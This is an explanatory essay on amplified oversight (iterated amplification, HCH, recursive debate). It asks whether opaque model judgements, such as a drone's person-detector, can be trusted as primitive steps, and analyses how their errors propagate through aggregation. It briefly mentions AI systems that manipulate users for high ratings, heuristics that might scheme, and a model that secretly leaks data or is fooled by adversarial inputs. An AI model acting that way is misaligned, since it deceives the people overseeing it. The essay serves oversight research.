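# Trusting opaque model judgements as the primitive steps of amplified oversight

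## Amplified oversight and the steps it does not break down

Amplified oversight, also known as scalable oversight, is a family of methods for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot reliably judge on their own. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) describes its aim as using AI to extend the reach of human judgement. Several of the best-known methods use decomposition. They split a question that is too hard for a human judge into smaller questions, get answers to those, and combine the answers. The splitting has to stop at some question, which may be one that a person can settle at a glance or one that goes to a learned model, such as an image classifier, whose answers nobody can explain.

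### Why split a question at all

Machine learning needs a training signal, a measure of how well a system is doing. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, sorted tasks by where that signal can come from. A program can score a game of Go, and a person can label an image or judge how well a car drives. Neither method works for designing a city's transit system, because no single person can take in all the considerations, and seeing how the finished system performs takes ten years. Developers then tend to fall back on a proxy they can measure, and heavily optimising a proxy can go badly wrong. For example, a system that maximises reported user satisfaction may keep up false appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings.

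Human judgement is already unreliable on much smaller tasks. Shi and colleagues collected 3,957 items like those an overseer might meet, from factual questions to whether an agent's plan is unsafe. Committees of three paid raters, working without help, got 62.5% of them right, while the AI model Sonnet got 65.3%. The researchers deliberately chose tasks on which both people and models make mistakes, so the figures don't estimate the accuracy of oversight in general, but they do make it hard to assume that a verdict is good just because a human gave it.

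Decomposition assumes two things about people: that they can split a task into smaller parts even when they cannot do all of it, and that they can do very small instances of it. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) gives the example of defending a network. Someone who could not do the whole job can still divide it into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact. They can also decide whether one line in a log file looks suspicious. If both assumptions hold, judgements about individual log lines can add up to a judgement about the whole network.

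### A landing in 99 frames

In a hypothetical case, a drone films its own landing, and a safety officer later has to decide whether the landing was safe, meaning only that nobody was on the landing pad. The film has 99 frames. The officer could check them all herself, but with a thousand landings a day she would face 99,000 frames, so she uses a vision model, a neural network that takes in an image and returns a label, here either "person" or "clear". This splits the question of whether the landing was safe into 99 smaller questions about whether a person is on the pad in a given frame, and some rule has to turn the 99 labels into a verdict.

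Under Rule A, the landing counts as unsafe if any frame shows a person. Under Rule B, the pad counts as clear if most of the 99 frames (at least 50) show it clear, so a person could stand on it for the other 49 without changing the verdict. Rule B makes sense only if the scene hardly changes during the film, so that the frames are 99 looks at the same thing. Rule A suits a danger that can arise in a single moment.

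The question and everything below it form a very shallow decomposition tree. Each of the 99 frame questions is a primitive step, which means it gets a direct answer without being split further. The safety officer is the overseer, the human (with or without AI help) whose judgement the arrangement is meant to extend.

Rules A and B are aggregators, which *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) defines exactly. An aggregator takes a question x, its subquestions y₁, …, y_q and their answers z₁, …, z_q, and returns yes or no. It must return the correct answer to x whenever every zᵢ is the correct answer to yᵢ. It may also reject a way of splitting x, for instance one that humans would find hard to verify. Rule A corresponds to one of the paper's examples, the logical AND, because the landing is safe if frames 1 through 99 are all clear. Rule B is a majority vote, which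 the paper also discusses. If any zᵢ is wrong, the definition allows any output.

The tree need not stop at whole frames. *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, an explainer on Christiano's approach, quotes his description of a game in which two debaters argue before a judge about the contents of an image. The claim that the image shows a cat because of its pointy ears is reduced to a claim about two lines that meet at a 60-degree angle, and so on down to a single pixel, which the judge may look at. A similar tree for frame 41 would end in pixels and contain no vision model. But it may not be possible to break every such question down that far. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), which sets out a structured argument that a system is safe, lists as one of its weak points the possibility that some truths can be known only through heuristics learned from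 many examples.

### Iterated amplification, HCH and recursive debate

Iterated amplification trains a model to answer questions by breaking them into subquestions. In the version that Christiano and colleagues tested, a human H receives a question, asks the current model X a fixed number of subquestions one at a time, and then answers the original question. They write Amplifyᴴ(X) for this team of one human and several copies of the model. X is then trained by supervised learning to predict the team's answer, the improved X joins the next team, and the process repeats. At first X answers at random, so H does all the work, but as X improves, H mostly coordinates. X learns to produce the team's answer directly, without writing out the subquestions, through whatever internal computation training produces.

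Their experiments covered five algorithmic puzzles, such as finding the distance between two points in a graph of up to 64 points, and used a hand-written program in place of H. X learned the puzzles almost as fast as a model trained on the true answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the program per puzzle, while direct supervised learning needed tens of millions of labelled examples. However, the program was given the correct answers to primitive questions, such as whether an edge joins two points, instead of getting them from a model. The experiments are therefore good evidence that a model can learn from a decomposition, but they don't show what happens in trees whose primitive steps can err.

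HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is the idealised limit of the process. *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, a review by the research organisation Ought, introduces it with a worker who has 15 minutes for a short task. If the task is to multiply 351 by 5,019, she can ask another worker what 300 times 5,019 is. That worker also has 15 minutes and can ask subquestions in turn, up to a total of n calls. HCH is the case in which n has no limit. Every primitive step in it is a person thinking for a few minutes, and people make mistakes. Ought points out that a wrong answer in the middle of the tree can spoil the final one if the workers who receive it are not careful enough.

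A debate follows a single path through the tree of possible arguments, so nobody has to work through the whole tree. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a zero-sum game in which two models argue over a question in short alternating statements, and a human then decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. *Writeup*, an account by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues of work at OpenAI in late 2019, made the recursion explicit. Each round singles out one contested claim for the next round to address, and the judge's view of the last and narrowest round decides the whole debate. For the drone, one model might claim that all 99 frames are clear. If its opponent claims that a person is standing in frame 41, the judge needs to look only at that frame.

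Actual use lags well behind these designs. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier laboratory running scalable oversight protocols in production. Li and colleagues mention the nearest thing to an exception, large-scale training for mathematical reasoning in which one model criticises a proof and another criticises the criticism.

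### Where learned models enter the tree

*Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk on debate research, expresses the hope that every answer people rely on will trace back to a point where a human fully understood why it was correct. A tree could meet that standard if it ends in log lines or single pixels, but a tree that ends in a learned model does not. A model can end up at the bottom of a tree in more than one way.

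Iterated amplification includes opaque steps by design. After the first rounds, subquestions go to X, which answers them without breaking them down. A question that a team split into a dozen pieces in one round can be answered by a single call to a network in the next. In the drone case, the safety officer might have settled frame 41 by asking about shapes, shadows and edges, but the next X just returns "person". Researchers can measure how closely X matches the team, and in the puzzle experiments X was always less accurate than the team it imitated, but they no longer have the pieces that would have let someone check a particular answer.

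A designer can also use a specialised outside model as a tool. The literature on amplification discusses this case only in passing. *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* reports Christiano's view that an overseer who sees only small pieces of a text will translate it worse than someone who reads whole sentences, and that it would be acceptable to work out how to use outside resources, such as human translators, safely. Ought suggests giving workers a function that looks things up, for example on Wikipedia. The drone's vision model is a tool in this sense. X learned from the overseer's own team, but an outside party may have trained the vision model on other images and for another purpose.

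The judge can also be a model. To save human time, Irving and colleagues proposed training a model to predict human verdicts and letting it decide most debates, with occasional checks in which a human judges the same debate. Christiano and colleagues likewise trained a model, H′, to imitate how H splits questions and combines answers. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) notes that the amplification step does not always need a human. The debate safety case relies on simulated human judges and lists their competence as something that still needs an argument. In the drone debate, the judge that looks at frame 41 could therefore be another vision model.

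Results with human judges do not automatically carry over to models standing in for them. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 41.3% to 57.6%, while no arrangement of several language-model judges significantly improved their accuracy as a group. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a similar limit: debate does not significantly outperform asking the weak model the question directly unless the debaters have information that the judge lacks. However, debate did help a model judge in Irving and colleagues' first experiment. The judge was a small image network that had learned to recognise handwritten digits from a few random pixels. With six random pixels, it was right 59.4% of the time. When an honest and a lying debater chose the six pixels between them, and the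 liar had to commit to one false answer in advance, the honest debater won on 88.9% of the images. The debaters saw the whole digit and the judge did not, so one would expect debate to help in this case.

### What an opaque step leaves open

The safety officer can read the label that the vision model returns for frame 41 and compare it with the image, but she cannot follow how the network got from the pixels to the label. A step is opaque when the overseer can see its answer but cannot follow how the model reached it. An opaque step can still be reliable, since a network that nobody understands may be right nearly every time.

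Theorists idealise an opaque judgement as an oracle, which answers any query but whose workings nobody can inspect. Li and colleagues model human judgement as an oracle that answers questions with yes or no, and *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) models a computation as a circuit in which some gates call an oracle. There is a case for treating people this way because, as Ought says of the human worker, "her brain is a black box to us". Even in HCH, which consists only of people, nobody can inspect the most basic steps.

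However, a human at the bottom of the tree has a special status, because the scheme aims to extend her judgement, and on questions of value there may be no further standard to measure it against. The vision model doesn't have this status, because whether someone was on the pad is a matter of fact, and its label can be wrong.

Suppose a technician in grey overalls crouches on grey concrete for the whole film, and the model returns "clear" for all 99 frames. Rule A then returns "safe" and Rule B returns "clear". Both rules have worked as defined, and an overseer who checked the splitting and the combining would find no mistake. A sound tree passes on whatever answers its primitive steps return, which leaves open what justifies trusting those steps when they are opaque.

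## Whether to admit a step that cannot explain itself

A designer who distrusts opaque steps could try to do without them, and make every branch of the tree run down to something a person can check, such as a pixel or a line in a log file. The argument that this won't work has three premises:

1. There are abilities that their owner can use only by running them whole.
2. A tree can't split an ability whose parts its operator can't get at.
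3. Systems that go without such abilities will lose out to systems that have them.

If all three hold, a tree good enough to compete must contain opaque steps.

### Abilities that only run whole

The standard example comes from Wei Dai, who has debated Christiano's approach with him at length. A person sees many English phrases next to their French translations and in time can translate new ones. In formal terms, she learns to predict f(x) from x by seeing many pairs (x, f(x)). But she may have no access to what she has learned except by translating, and she can't list the rules she followed. Wei Dai compares her knowledge to connection weights deep in a neural network, which are useful only on inputs like those in training. For a translator, those inputs are whole sentences with their context. If she sees one word at a time, she can't use much of what she knows.

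*Intuition*, a post in a series on factored cognition (the idea that people can solve hard problems by splitting them up), extends the point to all thinking. It starts from the AI researcher Rohin Shah's objection that a tree doesn't seem able to do what the mathematician Ramanujan did, which was to hear a hard problem, ask himself what form the answer should take, settle on a continued fraction, and have the answer. The post's answer is that such flashes aren't a special mode of thought, since someone who catches a ball also can't tell how her brain worked out where it would land. On this view, people speak of intuition only when they can't explain a result afterwards, and a mind is a library of primitives, computations that the brain runs without conscious access to the steps. Most people have one for 8 times 5, and a chess professional has many that turn a position on the board into an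 estimate of how promising it is.

An explanation may reveal little about how a judgement was made. In one of the post's examples, a mathematician feels that a conjecture is true and finds a short proof two minutes later. The proof is a good reason to believe the conjecture, but it isn't why she first believed it. Similarly, if a vision model printed a sentence of justification beside each label, the sentence would not show how the model got from the pixels to the label. An overseer could still check the sentence against the image and use it as separate evidence.

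Trees can use the primitives their workers already have, but they can't break them into smaller steps. *Intuition* describes two options, which are to help workers form new primitives or to get by with the old ones. New primitives mostly come from talent and long experience. The post treats the popular figure of 10,000 hours as doubtful, but anything close to it is out of reach for a worker who has 15 minutes. Starting with an expert gives the tree a better set of primitives, but the tree can't add much to it.

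A tree of workers can, in a sense, split any task. A translation network only does arithmetic, so workers could do its additions and multiplications one at a time. Wei Dai said he could see no other way for a tree to match the best machine translator. Each person would act as a "human transistor" and use none of her knowledge of French. Every step would be transparent, but nobody would understand the whole process.

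Eliezer Yudkowsky raised the same worry in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018). He imagined workers who live for one day, start out knowing arithmetic and can learn algebra by evening. He asked how a group of them could ever use Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks that has no everyday metaphor. If they do it by following rules they don't understand, their good intentions are no protection, because none of them can tell what the calculation is for. Christiano agreed that well-meaning parts don't guarantee a well-meaning whole. He attributed the remaining disagreement to how far cognitive work can be decomposed, and hoped that experiments on simple tasks would resolve it. The second premise therefore holds in a narrower form: a tree can't split these abilities into parts that mean anything to the people who handle them. For example,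 replacing the label on frame 41 with a few billion multiplications wouldn't help the safety officer understand it.

Christiano has described an AI that recommends a design for a particle accelerator and supports it with an argument about physics that nobody can follow. Its operators can approve the design and see what happens, or they can refuse everything they don't understand and permanently give up a large part of what the AI could do for them. A less careful rival doesn't have to refuse. How much this competitive disadvantage matters depends on the task. With ten landings a day, the officer could look at all 990 frames herself and would lose little by banning the vision model, but with a thousand landings a day she couldn't keep the service running without it.

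### Breaking the task down anyway

Christiano responded to the translation example by proposing to keep splitting the task, so that no worker sees a whole sentence, and to accept worse translations. After enough rounds of amplification, the system might have no knowledge of French and be able only to suggest consulting a dictionary. He called the result an impoverished overseer, able to respond only to the billion most common queries. He accepted this loss for the sake of security, because he expected very simple queries to leave little room for an input that misleads a careful person.

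Christiano also sketched how a tree of workers might translate text. Some workers would turn the source text into a representation of its meaning, and others would turn that meaning into the target language. Wei Dai gave him a subtly ambiguous sentence about undisciplined children who couldn't sit still. The tree would try each way of cutting the sentence in two, collect plausible meanings for both halves, and check which combinations made sense. Christiano thought the tree might need a very large search through examples of usage to find the less obvious reading, and he admitted that the procedure gets very complicated.

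Christiano needed to defend a claim about reasoning, not about knowledge of the world such as French. A system that has forgotten French can relearn it if it has a good policy for using outside information, including human experts. It can keep what it learns in a stored state as rich as any that ordinary training would have produced. For Christiano, the open question was whether enough copies of the impoverished overseer, working together, could still become arbitrarily capable reasoners or would get stuck. He granted that outside sources bring their own risks, but he thought it was useful to separate those risks from the problem of training the agent.

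In the landing case, this overseer would not know what a person looks like from above. It would know how to gather frames with reliable labels, how to compare two detectors, and when to phone someone at the site. But a sensible policy for using image data will very likely lead it to train a vision model, whose judgements would also be opaque. Relying on a model the overseer has chosen and tested is better than relying on a step it merely inherited, but the label on frame 41 is no easier to explain.

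Wei Dai doubted that the loss would stop at skills like French. Breaking down a request helpfully also draws on knowledge that people can't spell out, such as a sense of what the speaker probably meant. Someone with a shallow grasp of a language often doesn't notice that a sentence is ambiguous. Dai therefore expected an overseer built from small pieces to take requests too literally without realising it. Christiano answered that the core of the system didn't need to be good at such things from the start, but it had to avoid working against the user while it grew more competent. He counted misreading a request along the way as a failure of competence and not of alignment, which is his word for whether an AI is trying to do what its user wants. The distinction is reasonable, but it does little to help an overseer who relies on the answer.

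### The price in performance

Even if such a tree could eventually do everything, it might do so too late, because it may first need an ability that is harder to learn than the one it is meant to deliver. To translate by way of meanings, for example, a system has to learn linguistic analysis. Wei Dai pointed out in 2018 that machine learning systems could already learn to translate from pairs of sentences, but he knew of none that could learn enough linguistics to rebuild that skill.

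Christiano conceded that this is a general limit on iterated amplification. He argued that an AI that can detect a correlation but can't explain it has no choice but to act on it. A perfectly motivated human assistant with the same limits would do the same and would sometimes be wrong. Christiano therefore treated such errors as outside the problem he was trying to solve. He saw no way to avoid them without giving up competitiveness, and little reason to think them worse than an AI's other mistakes.

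Part of the translation example is now out of date, because language models can discuss grammar as well as translate. Another of Wei Dai's examples, predicting some property of a molecule, doesn't depend on the state of the art in the same way. Workers would have to simulate the molecule step by step, after first inventing quantum mechanics if they didn't already know it. Either way, the task looks much harder to learn than a direct mapping from molecules to the property. Christiano replied that the system could instead use whatever structure made the prediction possible. Sometimes that structure would be opaque and just happen to predict well, and using it would then require a separate argument that it was safe. Wei Dai asked why the overseer shouldn't openly train auxiliary models on measured data and consult them in the next round. Christiano agreed that the system might end up looking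 like that, though he expected more natural arrangements.

The leading advocate of splitting tasks further did accept opaque heuristics, provided that somebody confirms they are safe. He hoped that any heuristic pursuing a goal of its own would have to contain reasoning about how to reach it, and that an overseer could examine the parts of that reasoning. On this view, a heuristic without internal structure could be mistaken but could not scheme. This is plausible, but an overseer who finds no structure in a large network may have missed it.

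### A readable substitute

A middle course is to replace the intuition with something a person can read. Christiano's *Inaccessible Information* (2020) gives the motivation, using the example of a model trained to predict what Alice will say next. The model may come to represent her thoughts in detail, but its developers can check only its predictions of her words, so they have no direct way to find out from it what she is thinking. A month later, Christiano's *Learning the prior* (2020) proposed a remedy.

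Let D be a set of old frames with correct labels, and D* a set of new frames from another site without labels. The usual method fits a network to D and runs it on D*. Many different rules fit D equally well, and accidents of the training method decide which one the network picks up. Christiano's method instead searches for a text Z, a few pages of background guidance, that maximises

log Prior(Z) + Σ log P(y | x, Z),

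where the sum runs over all pairs of a frame x and its label y in D. Prior(Z) is the probability that a person gives to the guidance on its face. P(y | x, Z) is the probability that a person who takes the guidance as true gives to label y for frame x. During the search, models trained to imitate these two judgements stand in for the person. People then use the winning text, Z*, to label a random sample of D*, and a network learns from that sample to label the rest. Human readers carry the lesson from the old site to the new one, and the network only has to extend it within the new site.

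*Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')* (Barnes, 2021) illustrates the method with dog breeds. Every husky in the old photographs stands on snow, but some in the new ones stand on grass. Identifying huskies by their fluffy, wolf-like appearance works as well on the old photographs as identifying them by white pixels in the lower half of the image. A person would choose the first rule because her prior makes it far more plausible.

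Suppose likewise that everyone in the old landing frames wore an orange vest. Text A describes a person by head, trunk and limbs, and text B by a patch of orange. If both predict the old labels equally well and the officer finds A 1,000 times more plausible, she chooses A. But suppose D also contains blurred frames in which B gives the correct label a probability of 0.99 and A gives it only 0.5. Each such frame favours B by a factor of 1.98, so eleven of them outweigh her factor of 1,000. She can rely on her prior only while the wrong rule predicts the labels no better than the right one. Even when B is chosen, she could still read it, see that it was about orange, and reject it.

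That last advantage depends on the text staying readable, which is a problem for the proposal. Barnes notes that written instructions may not be able to compete with unconscious pattern recognition, and that a text containing everything a vision model has learned about images would be extremely long. It is even less clear how to write instructions about protein folding that a person could follow. One alternative is to attach notes to a network, for example that neuron 327 detects dog ears, and have a person judge whether the notes fit the wiring. If a supposed husky detector fires because of snow, with no contribution from ears or fur, she rejects the note. Some parts can remain black boxes, which Barnes counts as an advantage because a blind worker who has detectors for floppy ears and tails could sort dogs without doing arithmetic on pixels. But the ear detector is then itself an opaque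 primitive step, though a narrower one.

Christiano proposed that a second model should hold guidance too long to write out. He thought this was unlikely to work if the model stored one long text and returned any word on request. He preferred a huge tree of objects, each related to slightly simpler ones, down to pieces simple enough for a person to read, so that the model only has to unpack one step at a time. The search would produce a compact code, readable only in so far as the second model could unpack it. In later comments below the post, he became less optimistic about compressing so much. He wrote that if the substitute had to compete with ordinary training, it seemed that it "has to look quite a lot like the weights of a neural network". He also expected an image classifier built this way to remain vulnerable to adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a model), because the final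 network would still be an ordinary imitation of human labels. A readable text also doesn't help if the working model relies on something else, so a comment on *notes on learning the prior*, an explainer of the scheme, raises the possibility of restricting a model to act only on its human-readable knowledge base.

Neither post reports an experiment. Barnes calls imitative generalisation more of a research proposal than an algorithm, and Christiano says his post is nowhere near a convincing argument that the idea is feasible. For now, a designer who wants the performance of a learned model has to accept some of its judgements without an explanation.

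### When an unexplained judgement deserves trust

People often rely on each other's unexplained judgements, and psychologists have studied when they are right to. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career studying the errors of intuition, while Gary Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions without knowing how. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that such intuition can be skilled only if the environment is regular enough for the available cues to predict outcomes and the expert has had the chance to learn those regularities through long practice with good feedback. Firefighting can meet both conditions, but picking individual stocks and forecasting politics far ahead do not, however experienced the forecaster. They also warned that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether the conditions hold.

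The vision model largely meets the condition of regularity, because a person on the pad nearly always changes the image in recognisable ways, though a technician in grey overalls on grey concrete changes it much less. In training it also gets more practice than any fire commander, with immediate feedback. But that feedback comes from labels that people attached to the images, and if they overlooked crouching technicians, the model learned to overlook them too. Kahneman and Klein describe a similar problem with a physician who seemed able to predict which patients would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, and so spread the disease himself. Once the model is in service, feedback may stop altogether, because nobody goes back to check a landing it has passed unless someone was hurt.

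People often rely on the two conditions to judge a human expert because a record of the expert's performance would be hard to collect. The officer can collect such a record for the model by running it on 100,000 frames for which she knows the answer. She still needs the conditions when she uses the model on other frames, to ask whether the new site offers the same cues and where the known answers came from.

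Philosophers disagree about whether reliability is enough to justify a belief. Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, whether or not the believer knows that the process is reliable. The classic statement of this view is Alvin Goldman's *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979). Laurence BonJour replied in *Externalist Theories of Empirical Knowledge* (1980) with the case of Norman, who is a perfectly reliable clairvoyant on certain subjects but has no evidence for or against having such a power. Norman's clairvoyance leads him to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York City. BonJour argued that this belief is still irrational, because from Norman's perspective it is no better than a hunch.

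An officer who installs an untested vision model is in Norman's position, even if the model never makes a mistake. She lacks a reason to think its labels are reliable, and a good test record would give her one without explaining any of the labels. People are entitled to trust their own eyesight for much the same reason. BonJour's objection therefore counts only against opaque steps that nobody has vetted.

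However, a test record measures accuracy on a class of judgements, and any one label belongs to many classes. Suppose the model is wrong on one frame in 1,000, and that crouching figures in grey make up one frame in 2,000 and it gets all of them wrong. If frame 41 shows such a figure, its label comes from a process that is right 99.9% of the time on landing frames in general and never right on frames like this one. Philosophers call the problem of how to choose between such descriptions the generality problem. They have not agreed on a solution, but for the officer the useful figure is the accuracy on the frames that her tree will send.

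### Four demands on a primitive step

An overseer needs four things from a primitive step, and a step can provide any three without the fourth. It should be accurate on the inputs it gets, track the concept she has in mind, not work against her, and remain reliable when someone selects inputs to fool it.

Suppose a faulty chip flips one in ten of the vision model's labels at random. The labels are then wrong too often, even though the network recognises people properly and nothing in it works against the officer. An intruder who plans his clothes and timing gets past it no more often than one who doesn't.

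Suppose a model detects orange vests instead of people, at a site where a gate admits only people wearing vests, nobody can take a vest off inside, and nothing else on the pad is orange. The model labels every case correctly, and an intruder can't exploit the flaw because he can't get in without a vest. But the model has learned the wrong concept, an example of what researchers call a reasoning shortcut, and it will miss people once the site stops requiring orange vests.

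A model can also label every frame correctly, for the right reason and despite any attempt to fool it, while doing something else that harms the officer. Yudkowsky gives the example of a program that solves a Rubik's Cube and also manipulates the computer's memory to send mobile-phone signals. Verifying that the program solves the cube is easy, but verifying that it does nothing else is much harder. A vision system could likewise return perfect labels and pass the film to someone planning a break-in.

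Finally, suppose the model is accurate on ordinary landings, responds to people rather than vests, and only labels frames. By trial and error, an intruder finds a pattern to print on his jacket that makes the model return "clear". If this happens on one landing in a million, the model's average accuracy hardly changes. The error need not mean that the model lacks the concept of a person, since camouflage also fools human observers, who know what a person is. A test on ordinary landings at the site would expose the faulty chip, but the vest detector, the leaking system and the model fooled by the jacket could all get a perfect score.

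## How mistakes in primitive steps reach the final answer

Suppose the drone's vision model has learned what a person looks like and nobody is trying to fool it, but it still mislabels 1% of frames. Those errors can spoil most landings or almost none, depending on the aggregator and on whether the wrong labels are scattered or clustered.

### One per cent per frame

Suppose the pad is clear throughout a landing, and each of the 99 labels independently has a 1% chance of being wrong. Rule A calls the landing unsafe if any frame is labelled as showing a person, so it gives the right verdict only if all 99 labels are right, which has a probability of 0.99⁹⁹, or about 37%. The other 63% of clean landings end in a false alarm. On a day with a thousand clean landings, the officer would have about 630 false alarms to look into. To bring false alarms down to 1% of clean landings, she would need a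 model that errs on only one frame in 10,000.

Rule B misjudges a clear pad only if at least 50 of the 99 labels are wrong, and the chance of that is about 3 in 10⁷². Even if the model got 30% of frames wrong, Rule B would misjudge only about one landing in 64,000. When the scene doesn't change, Rule B is a robust computation, meaning that its result stays the same if a small fraction of the primitive answers change, whereas a single wrong label can change the result of Rule A. But the officer can't just switch to Rule B if people might cross the pad briefly, because it would miss them.

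Now suppose the labels are all correct on 99% of landings, and on the remaining 1% rain on the lens makes every label wrong. A test on frames drawn from many landings would show the same error rate as before, 1%, but the verdicts fail at very different rates:

| Rule and scene | Wrong verdicts if frames err separately | Wrong verdicts if rain spoils whole landings |
|---|---|---|
| Rule A, pad clear throughout | 63% | 1% |
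| Rule A, person present throughout | 1 in 10¹⁹⁸ | 1% |
| Rule B, pad clear throughout | 3 in 10⁷² | 1% |
| Rule B, person present throughout | 3 in 10⁷² | 1% |

Rain puts all the wrong labels in a few landings, so Rule A raises fewer false alarms. But it cancels the benefit of voting under Rule B. Taking ten times as many frames would leave the failure rate at 1%, because every extra frame would come through the same wet lens.

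### Errors that come back

The officer could run the model several times on each frame instead of adding frames. This reduces errors from fresh noise, such as the faulty chip that flips labels at random. If each run errs independently with probability ε, a majority of three runs is wrong with probability 3ε² − 2ε³. For ε = 1% that is about 0.03%, and Rule A's false alarms fall from 63% of clean landings to 2.9%. Five runs per frame bring them down to about 0.1%. But an ordinary image classifier returns the same label every time it gets the same image, so its errors are persistent and repeated runs don't reduce them.

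An error can persist across runs without being shared between frames. An odd shadow may make the model mislabel frame 41 on every run but have no effect on frame 42. Rerunning the model does not correct this mistake, but Rule B tolerates it. A voltage drop may instead corrupt all 99 labels in one run and none in the next, so rerunning corrects the error and extra frames do not. The crouching technician in grey causes an error that is both persistent and shared, so neither rerunning the model nor adding frames helps.

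Multimodal models, which take in images as well as text, make both fresh errors, which vary between tries, and persistent ones, which repeat. In *HumanSightBench*, Su, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked eight of these models 2,876 short visual questions, three times each. One picture showed a speech bubble containing the misspelt word "cirto". Four models, including OpenAI's flagship GPT-6 Astra, read it as "grito", Spanish for "shout", on all three tries. The same four said every time that a fox glancing to the left was looking at the viewer. Asked how many rings in a picture had a certain colour, GPT-6 Astra answered 56, 78 and 121. The correct number was 106. Repeating the ring question at least reveals that something is wrong, because the answers differ, but the twelve matching answers about the fox look like strong confirmation.

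The questions were easy for people, and three annotators had to solve each one independently before it was included. GPT-6 Astra did best, with 65.6%, and the weakest model scored 24.0%, even though a question counted as solved if any of a model's three tries was right. On counting, no model scored above 27.5%. The researchers removed questions that were easy for the models, so these figures don't measure everyday error rates. But they show that a leading model can still fail repeatedly at things most people do without effort.

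Error rates are much lower on ordinary questions. In *Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026), a combination of 12 vision-language models scored 97.35% on yes-or-no questions about everyday photographs. Part of the remaining 2.65% reflects disagreement among the people who supplied the reference answers, and a detector built for one landing pad might do better. But if a model had an independent 2.65% chance of error on each frame, Rule A would raise a false alarm on 93% of clean landings.

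Some visual errors persist even when models work through a task in several steps. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) classified 8,573 failures by 24 multimodal models and traced 66% of those on still images to perception. Working in steps reduced nearly every type of failure by 19% to 37%. The exception was mistaking things that overlap in a flat picture for things that line up in space, which fell only from 102 cases to 101. A model could make this mistake with a drone's camera image whenever someone standing behind the pad appears to be on it.

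### Reliability amplification

Large trees multiply small error rates. If a team in iterated amplification asks ten subquestions and any one bad answer spoils the result, an error rate of 1% per answer becomes 9.6% for the team. When the next model learns to imitate that team, a team built on the new model goes wrong 63% of the time. In 2016 Christiano was looking for a remedy that would turn an agent that usually works into one that is about as capable but fails much less often, which he called reliability amplification.

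His definition treats the agent as a random draw that is well-behaved with probability 1 − ε and adversarial with probability ε. The task is to combine several draws into an agent that is bad with a much smaller probability δ. Christiano proposed drawing three agents and letting them talk. Each then suggests an action and votes for every suggestion it approves of, and one of the suggestions with the most votes is carried out. The probability that at least two of the agents are bad is only about 3ε². If just one is bad, the method works to the extent that the two good agents recognise good suggestions better than chance.

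Voting can easily identify a bad answer when the task is to choose a label such as "person", because two correct agents give the same answer. This may not be easy with an open-ended task. If there are 99 good plans and one bad one, and the good agents can't agree on a plan, the votes don't show which plan is bad. Christiano also assumed that the agents are about equally able, since a much cleverer bad agent could sway the other two. Arguing also takes time away from the task.

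Whether such a vote offsets the growth of errors depends on the initial error rate. Suppose each round of amplification makes ten calls, as above, and is followed by a perfect vote among three teams. An initial error rate of 1% then grows to 2.6% after one round, while a rate of 0.1% shrinks to 0.03%. The break-even rate is about 0.35%, so the method can only preserve the reliability of an agent that already errs less often than that.

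This assumes that the three agents fail independently on a given question. Three copies of one fixed classifier would all cast the same vote. Voting can even increase the error rate. If a model answers a particular question wrongly 60% of the time, the majority of three independent runs is wrong 65% of the time. Christiano's definition excludes such questions because it requires a well-behaved agent to behave well on every input. He treated inputs that reliably trigger a failure, including those chosen to do so, as a separate problem. Reliability amplification therefore doesn't reduce persistent failures that the agents share, only independent ones.

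### Different models, similar mistakes

Voting among copies of one model can't remove its persistent errors, but voting among models from different companies might. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 349 language models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on another. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 42% of the time on the first leaderboard, against 13% for random choices, and 60% of the time on the second, against 33%. Models from the same developer shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when their developers and architectures differed.

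With only two labels to choose from, two models that are both wrong always agree. For the officer, what matters is how often they go wrong on the same frames, and raw agreement is a misleading guide to that because two accurate models agree most of the time anyway. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure that, for two labels and no stated probabilities, reduces to

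κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

Here c_obs is the observed rate of agreement and c_exp is the rate expected from two independent models with the same accuracies. If two detectors are each right on 99% of frames, c_exp is 0.99² + 0.01² = 0.9802. If they agree on 99% of frames, κ is about 0.5, and half of each detector's errors are on frames the other also gets wrong. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 language models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with others in its band from different developers. The overlap in mistakes rose with accuracy, and harder questions accounted for little of the rise. They concluded that a jury of models may lose its independence just as errors become harder for people to spot.

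Later work has translated such correlations into a number of votes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, uses a formula from survey statistics,

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where k is the number of models and φ the average correlation between the errors of two of them. If φ is 0, as with separate errors, k models count as k votes. If φ is 1, as with the rain, they count as one. Kohli asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. With φ at 0.39, the nine models were worth 2.18 votes, and no number of similar models could be worth more than about 2.6. Their majority was right 72.0% of the time, against 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% for a simulated panel with independent errors. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong on 9.1% of items. Many of the items were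 ones on which people disagree, so some of these "errors" may be defensible readings, but the simulation did allow for differences in difficulty.

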